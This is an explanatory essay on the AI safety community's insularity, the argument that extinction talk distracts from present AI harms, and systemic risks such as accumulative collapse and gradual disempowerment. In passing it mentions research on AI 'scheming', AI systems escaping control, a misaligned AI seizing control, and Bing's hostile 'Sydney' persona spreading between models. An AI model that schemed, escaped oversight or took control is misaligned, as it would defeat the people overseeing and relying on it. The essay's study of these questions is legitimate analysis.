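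Others blamed secrecy and deference. Ajeya Cotra thought some groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published too little for fear of helping companies build more capable AI, so their work got little criticism from people with other perspectives. Four of the 17 said many members didn't think enough for themselves, and some described a habit of adopting the views of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was intentional, because members wanted to work only with people who shared their views.

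These interviews show that insularity was a familiar complaint within the field by early 2024, but not how many members shared it. McLean chose people partly for their variety of opinion and didn't raise every topic with everyone, so eight is a minimum for this group and a poor guide to the field as a whole. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available to answer the criticism. The field has grown a great deal since. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But newcomers often learn the field from people already in it.

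### How do forums, funders and jargon keep a field closed?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues imagine how a student might join the community. She starts with a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then finds web forums where people discuss how AI will shape humanity's future. The discussions persuade her to work on risks from AI, so she takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. The example shows how one set of people could supply someone's friends, career advice and reading for years.

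LessWrong is open to anyone and hosts quick, detailed discussions, while the more selective Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. According to Transformer, people usually earn it by posting good work on LessWrong, and having a job in alignment research isn't enough. An experienced sociologist or labour economist would therefore usually have to build a reputation on LessWrong before joining the Alignment Forum. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which summarises the work of Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can check their work.

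In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described the reasons safety researchers outside universities tended to give him for their absence from the usual machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, or that they were too busy.

Jargon adds to the problem. It saves time among people who know it, but many of the AI experts in Field's survey didn't know specific safety concepts. People can't easily criticise an argument if they don't know its terms, and those who learn the terms often learn them from people who accept the argument.

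Shared funding can have a similar effect. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds MATS and other training programmes, and many of the organisations that might hire their graduates. Many people in the field also live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and have friends or partners at the same few employers. A researcher who thinks the field has the wrong priorities may therefore have to disagree with their mentor, their funder and the people they live with.

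Interpretability may be an example of the effect on research. It was the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety calls the enthusiasm for one branch of it "misguided", and attributes that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of related grant-makers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to this branch ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. But academics have joined in too, partly because students wanted supervisors and funders wanted people to support. Google DeepMind has scaled back some of its own interpretability work. Fashion and shared funding may have pushed people towards interpretability, but researchers still disagree about its value.

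Some critics find the same problem in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In a paper that Transformer quotes, they compare this research to studies of ape language some fifty years ago, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. They note that a small, overlapping group of authors, who already expect very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers that report scheming. The critics want stricter evidence because they take the danger seriously.

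### Is there a case for a close-knit field?

Many safety researchers expect dangerous systems within a few years and think ordinary academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, since overworked reviewers increasingly use chatbots to do the reviewing. Working with people they already trust also saves researchers time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

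The safety community didn't choose all of its isolation. It worked almost alone for close to a decade. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the community to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who expected a hostile reception from journals had good reason to set up their own forums.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that separate communities following their own lines of inquiry are less likely to share the same mistakes, and that a forced merger could dilute both. This is a good reason to keep the safety and ethics fields distinct, but it also counts against too much agreement within the safety community.

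Researchers studying the newest models have a strong reason to work quickly. That mainly justifies posting results online before peer review, as machine-learning researchers of all kinds now do, but it doesn't justify choosing colleagues and critics from a small circle. Speed is less useful for questions about jobs or news media, where researchers may save more time by asking someone who has studied the subject for twenty years.

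The field's links with universities suggest that it isn't isolated. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by two social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps who co-wrote 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but worked less with outsiders, while elite universities were the most central institutions. People who had worked at more than one institution, often moving between universities and companies in mid-career, made up under 10% of authors but over 60% of those who best connected the rest. The students call the field a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

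The students chose the papers by hand from the community's own reading lists and forums to map what its members regard as the canon. One commenter replied that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that universities might look central partly because such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students accepted that this was possible, and added that people on the programmes might list the university where they are studying as their affiliation. Because each paper adds an average of about nine new names, a few shared authors are also enough to connect almost everyone. The map shows that companies, nonprofits and academics work together on safety, but because links to universities are often to their computer science departments, it doesn't show that they work with people who study institutions or employment.

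The community's ideas reach well beyond its members. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropic money places journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists already share the community's assumptions about AI. She estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Ahmed doesn't compare these journalists' work with their colleagues', so her concern that they spread an ideology is only a suspicion. But if she is right about the community's reach, critics can't also say that nobody outside hears it. They could more plausibly complain that it takes in little from other fields while its own ideas reach newspapers and governments.

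The same complaint might apply to AI ethics, but there is much less evidence about that field. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the ethics community in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that sociological research on it is largely lacking. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, vocabulary and funders, and may defer to their own leading figures, but few people have interviewed them about this.

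## Does talk of existential risk draw attention away from present harms?

There is little evidence that talk of existential risk has drawn much attention away from the harms AI causes now. In experiments, people who read about extinction mostly worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs as much as before. But such experiments don't measure effects on laws, grants and careers, where the evidence is weaker and mostly dates from 2023 and 2024.

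### What do critics think is lost?

The open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in AI training provoked one of the best-known versions of the distraction argument. Within days, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru runs. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of three ongoing harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media spreading, and power becoming concentrated among a few people. They also objected to describing AI systems as agents with minds of their own, which they said hides the responsibility of the companies that build them.

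*Nature*'s editors made a similar argument that June in an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

*AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, lists more of the harms, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Bender and Hanna complained that the voluntary commitments resulting from AI executives' meeting with President Biden in the summer of 2023 hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of stressing real ones.

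*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, explains how talk of extinction might distract from present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one subject. The researchers, one of whom is a vice president at Google, conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting resources from harms such as biased decisions and lost privacy.

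Work on existential risk does not necessarily take resources from work on present harms, because the resources could come from somewhere else. Effective altruists who moved from malaria nets to AI safety, for example, may have taken money and careers from global health without taking anything from AI ethics. Richards and colleagues argue more convincingly that laws meant to prevent extinction could directly get in the way of work on present harms. If a government restricted the open release of AI models to stop a future system from escaping control, it might also make models less transparent and protect monopolies.

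Critics still argue that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complains in Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that talk of doom crowds out more pressing dangers. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse.

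People usually call something a distraction only if they think it matters less than what it distracts from. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, and compare the case for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price replies that the worse a potential disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Whether it is worth losing some attention to other harms therefore depends partly on who is right about the risk.

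### Does the argument survive a formal test?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

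- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract from them follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They ask of each effect whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

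Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of existential risk, since its success attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. Their explanation is convincing for 2023 but less so over a longer period, because fear of superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. They also object that more investment in AI doesn't by itself reduce attention to present harms and could pay for work on them, which is true whatever caused the increase.

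Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists, as well as executives, signed the 2023 extinction statement. Hanna and Bender described the signatories as "hundreds of industry leaders", but Brauner and Chan, who helped collect the signatures, say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most were academics who didn't work for industry. However, a list of signatures doesn't show who gets meetings with ministers. Swoboda and colleagues' stronger point is that executives in other industries, including tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. AI executives' wealth and connections would probably give them influence over policy even if nobody mentioned extinction.

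Swoboda and colleagues are least convincing on how companies frame the discussion. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. But Google was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company can silence its employees while its leaders talk about the distant future. AI companies have also issued much louder warnings since the paper appeared. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies' framing could cause some distraction if it was abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist and explicitly played down current harms.

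Their evidence on legislation was good when they wrote. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Both examples are now out of date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that autumn Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models. But within weeks he also signed one on the dangers of companion chatbots, which suggests that a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm in the same session.

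Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because more attention to one subject doesn't always mean less for another. Brauner and Chan give a reason to expect this when they argue that present and future harms share causes, such as designers' inability to make systems do exactly what they intend. For example, one health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm measured need by past spending. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because the health system had spent less on them in the past. Independent auditors could look for this kind of failure and for signs that an AI system was escaping control.

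Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless. Their objections defeat the claim that distraction follows automatically from the four effects, but leave open the simpler claim of Richards and colleagues that laws, money and attention are limited. Testing that claim requires evidence about what people and institutions do.

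### What happens when people read about extinction?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

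The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening text, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Study 2, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. Study 3 measured all three.

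Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. But every group in Study 3 considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms more likely. Participants rated the impact of the two about equally.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a result is statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

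| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

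Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though only one of these increases is statistically significant. The seventh is a 0.42-point fall in Study 2's ratings of impact, which is just short of significance. People who had read about extinction may have seen biased software or misinformation as less serious by comparison, even if they thought these harms were just as likely.

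This fall didn't appear in Study 3. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely among the people it sampled. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. Either difference might have contributed. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title is stronger than their results support.

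The design also limits what the studies can show. The control group read nothing, so the studies measure the effect of reading about extinction compared with reading no AI news. Critics worry more that an editor will run a story about extinction instead of one about, say, wrongful arrests. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. And participants read only five short items, while the public has had years of coverage.

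So the experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. But they can't show whether talk of existential risk led a legislator to drop a bill on hiring software, a foundation to turn down a civil rights group, or a student to choose alignment over labour economics.

### Have laws, grants and careers moved away from present harms?

Grunewald made an early attempt to answer this question in late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on it. He looked at policy, Google searches, the online followings of AI ethics advocates and grants to their organisations after worry about extinction surged that spring.

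Grants to some of the best-known critics went up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have reflected priorities from before the surge in talk of existential risk.

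Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose. This is weak evidence against distraction, because ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, and searches for bias might have risen further without the talk of extinction. Grunewald tried to separate the two influences statistically. Most of the effects he estimated were too small to distinguish from zero, although interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches for copyright and increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. His estimates assume that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

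Judging by Grunewald's check, a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics is very unlikely, but the check covers only the first few months. Safety funders have multiplied their spending since then.

Existential risk funding displaces work on present harms only if it takes money or staff that this work would otherwise have had. Even very large safety grants don't show that this happened. If Coefficient Giving had never heard of existential risk, its donors might have bought more malaria nets, which would have left researchers studying biased hiring software no better off. People may still think these donors should fund work on job losses, but then they need to argue that the work is a better use of the money than preventing catastrophe.

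Research inside AI companies is the most plausible example of existential risk drawing attention away from present harms. An AI company has a limited number of researchers, so the growth in alignment work that Strauss and colleagues found may well have taken researchers away from work on bias. But alignment also makes chatbots more useful to paying customers, so the companies may have expanded this work for purely commercial reasons. Following individual researchers or team budgets over time would help separate these explanations.

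There is even less evidence about newspapers. The science writer Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. This is an opinion, and testing it would require counting stories about both kinds of harm over several years. Even then, a rise in stories about extinction might mean only that newspapers were publishing more about AI.

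### Did existential-risk advocacy narrow Britain's AI institute?

The UK's AI institute is a clearer case of a public body dropping a present harm. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A critic could reasonably see this as support for the distraction argument, since the institute would still work on weapons but no longer focus on bias.

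The timing suggests a different cause. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit, ministers were talking openly about losing control of AI, yet the institute's plans covered the whole range of risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The government dropped bias from those plans fifteen months later, after its interest had moved towards economic growth and national security. It announced the change days after an AI summit in Paris where the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI, and where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing declaration. The government also dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name at the same time, which would be strange if advocates of AI safety had been behind the change.

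Safety advocates may still have influenced which work survived. They had spent years persuading officials that weapons and cyberattacks were among the most serious risks from AI. When ministers wanted a shorter list, those risks were already on it, and there were already staff who knew how to test for them. But governments tend to protect security work when they narrow an agency's remit, so ministers might have kept the same items without any advice. The change shows that a government can abandon work on bias while continuing to study catastrophic risks, but there is no good evidence that studying catastrophic risks caused it to abandon the work on bias.

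### Do companies talk about extinction to escape regulation?

Many critics also claim that AI companies stress extinction because it suits them. This claim needs separate evidence, because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it distracts people. When the heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

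One version of the claim is that frightening stories about AI serve as advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses one about GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has repeated. OpenAI published nearly the same story in its documentation for the model, without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. A company that voluntarily makes its product sound scarier than it is may be getting excellent free publicity. Bender made a similar point to the BBC in May 2026 when she called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

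Another version concerns regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with a December 1953 meeting at which American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies facing regulation take a very different approach and flood the debate with possible future risks. This theory needs more evidence than usual, because most industries have tried to persuade governments that their products are safe, and a company that says its product might kill everyone is inviting strict laws. Swoboda and colleagues make the same objection.

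In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to the critics at length. He distinguishes three supposed motives for such a plot: making the product sound powerful, distracting people from present harms, and winning rules that only a few large, well-connected companies could meet. He considers all three clearly false and thinks the plot would be foolish in any case.

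He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and several former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave up, or risked losing, valuable shares to speak out. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry, although it doesn't show why their executives repeat it.

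Alexander also argues that some company leaders held these views long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate, because he feared they would neglect safety in a race. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid such a race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is accurate, Brockman saw no commercial advantage in the idea.

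This history makes it hard to believe that Amodei made up his fears to sell a product. It is weaker evidence about the motives of executives who started warning later. It is also weaker evidence about how companies use sincere beliefs, since someone can honestly fear extinction and also notice that the fear impresses investors.

Some people in the industry, however, have made the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned against letting speculation about the future crowd out current problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios at the Bletchley summit. This argument can serve a company's interests too. Meta released many of its models openly and stood to lose from the restrictions some safety advocates wanted, while a company that keeps its models private might gain from them.

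How companies respond to proposed binding rules is better evidence of motive than public statements, which are poor evidence on either side. A company that warns of extinction looks self-serving if it then lobbies against an enforceable safety law, but is probably sincere if it supports one that would slow its own products.

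## Do systemic harms matter even to someone worried chiefly about catastrophe?

People who care only about preventing an existential catastrophe still have reason to study some systemic harms, because these could cause one slowly or make a sudden one more likely. Researchers have described several ways this might happen, but nobody has shown how probable any of them is, so it is unclear how much work on systemic harms they justify.

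This version of the neglect charge is harder for the safety community to dismiss than the distraction argument, because it is based on the community's own goal of preventing catastrophe.

### How could many small harms lead to collapse?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

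Her main example is a scenario for the year 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms in it: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It unfolds in five steps:

1. Separate harms spread. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make it hard to know what is true. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch people more closely, and people censor themselves. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
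2. Society becomes less resilient. Few people trust officials or the news, many have no wages, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Automated trading makes markets unstable.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
4. The failures spread. Markets crash, hospitals and communications break down, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them, which makes it harder to restore order.
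5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

The second step matters most to the argument. A country with trusted officials and financially secure households might get through the same blackout. Without them, it would also be vulnerable to a pandemic or a banking crisis, so stopping the cyberattack would leave much of the danger in place. But safety researchers already try to prevent events like a cyberattack on three continents, so someone could accept the whole scenario and still put cyber defence first.

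The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse would spread widely, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, and economies did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis that is much easier to defend, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that may not be existential.

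### Can AI make other dangers worse?

A systemic harm could also matter without causing society to collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, such as a war between great powers. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen applied the idea to AI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They argued that AI already affects public information and the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and that these effects could increase the risk from known dangers such as nuclear war even if no one builds a superintelligence.

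Political distrust could matter even to someone who mainly fears misaligned AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects is 1% from nuclear war and 5% from misaligned AI. If distrust makes each disaster a tenth more likely, because governments find it harder to agree on anything, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the first risk and 0.5 to the second. Removing the distrust would then reduce the overall risk slightly more than a technical research programme that cut the risk from misaligned AI by half a point.

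Nobody has measured the effect of distrust, and a different guess about it could reverse the result. But the safety community already accepts this kind of reasoning in at least one case. Many safety researchers worry about competition between AI companies because it could lead the companies to release dangerous systems too early, even though competition doesn't kill anyone by itself.

### What if institutions no longer need people?

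In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how existential catastrophe could happen without a sudden shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

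If AI systems replace human labour and judgment, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the factory without the strikers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If most income went to the owners of AI systems instead, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. This could happen without any company intending it, because firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and students would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take.

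AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had good reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and are often less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues think taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Automated police and armies would also replace people who can now refuse orders.

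Their argument about culture is more speculative. Destructive ideologies have always needed living believers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems that write and spread ideas to one another might remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the case shows how a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through text on the internet.

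Governments might respond to people's loss of economic power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This could make people's loss of political power worse, because they would rely on the state for income when it no longer depended on them.

This argument matters to people worried about catastrophe because technical alignment wouldn't prevent the outcome it describes. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, employers could still replace their staff and ministers could still stop needing voters. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to prevent this.

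*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk as harms that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it needs no such event. The economy could grow quickly throughout, and people could live comfortably while losing any say over their future. In a worse version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. The comfortable version would still be existential under Bostrom's definition if the loss of control were permanent and drastic enough, but people who care mainly about survival might not consider it a catastrophe.

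### What evidence would count against these arguments?

Each argument makes predictions that researchers could check, at least in part.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | As AI harms spread, societies recover more slowly from shocks, and failures in one sector spread to others | Recovery stays as fast, and failures stay as contained, while AI use grows |
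| Existential risk factors | AI's social effects make war, pandemics or misaligned AI harder to prevent | Countries with more AI-driven disinformation or job loss cooperate and handle emergencies as well as others |
| Gradual disempowerment | As AI does more of the work, people lose their share of income and governments respond less to them | AI does most of the work in a country, and its people keep their income and political influence |

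The most useful evidence might arrive too late. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple economic model in which wages rise while AI automates some tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. If the model is right, we could learn little from rising wages over the next few years about whether people will eventually lose their economic power. An argument that fits both rising and falling wages is hard to refute, though it could still be true.

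Oil-rich countries already offer a partial test. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large source of income that doesn't come from citizens' work. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' labour and taxes. Institutions would face a much harder test in a country that needed neither.

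### Are the slow dangers too remote?

Critics can object that scenarios like MISTER need too many things to go wrong. If a catastrophe requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five is only about 3%. But the steps in Kasirzadeh's scenario aren't independent, since a market crash is much more likely after a continent-wide blackout. MISTER is also only one of many combinations of harms. And a sudden AI takeover would require several steps too: someone has to build a powerful enough system, it has to have the wrong goals, and people have to fail to stop it.

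A related problem is that nobody knows which harms to prevent first. When critics call the accumulative hypothesis too complex to be useful, Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to monitor how harms interact. She proposes central control of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies, somewhat like financial regulators, that would each watch one sector and share warnings. This is sensible, but she acknowledges that researchers still need to identify the warning signs and model how the harms affect one another. Until they do, a funder can't easily tell whether $10 million would improve resilience more if spent on local news or on backup power for hospitals.

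*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is riskier for Kasirzadeh, since mass unemployment and unstable markets might leave investors with less money for data centres and slow AI progress before the final shock. Kulveit and colleagues can defend it more easily, because businesses in their scenario may be doing very well.

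Societies also adapt. Displaced workers have found new jobs after earlier waves of automation, and people have become more aware of spam and online radicalisation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that past machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may be able to do the new jobs too, and may change culture faster than people can learn to protect themselves. The historical record so far supports the critics, but adaptation has never been automatic. Someone had to notice that factories were dangerous before governments could regulate them, so societies' ability to adapt is partly a reason to study slow harms.

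Timing is a more serious objection. If a misaligned AI seized control by 2030, people would no longer be in charge to deal with the problems of 2040. Slow harms usually leave time to correct mistakes, so a small field could reasonably work first on preventing a takeover, which may come sooner and would allow no recovery.

However, slow harms can also require early action. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have the most power to protect their position now, while employers and governments still need them. Slow harms could also make a takeover easier, since a government that few people trust would struggle to impose unpopular limits on AI companies. How much timing should matter depends on when someone expects dangerous systems to arrive. If they expect them within three years, most research on labour markets would come too late to help. If they think it may take fifteen, or have no idea,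 they have good reason to support both kinds of work.

### How do experts rank systemic risks?

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. About 45% of the panel worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies.

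For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective steps. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if no new protections are added.

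| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new protections | Chance with practical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

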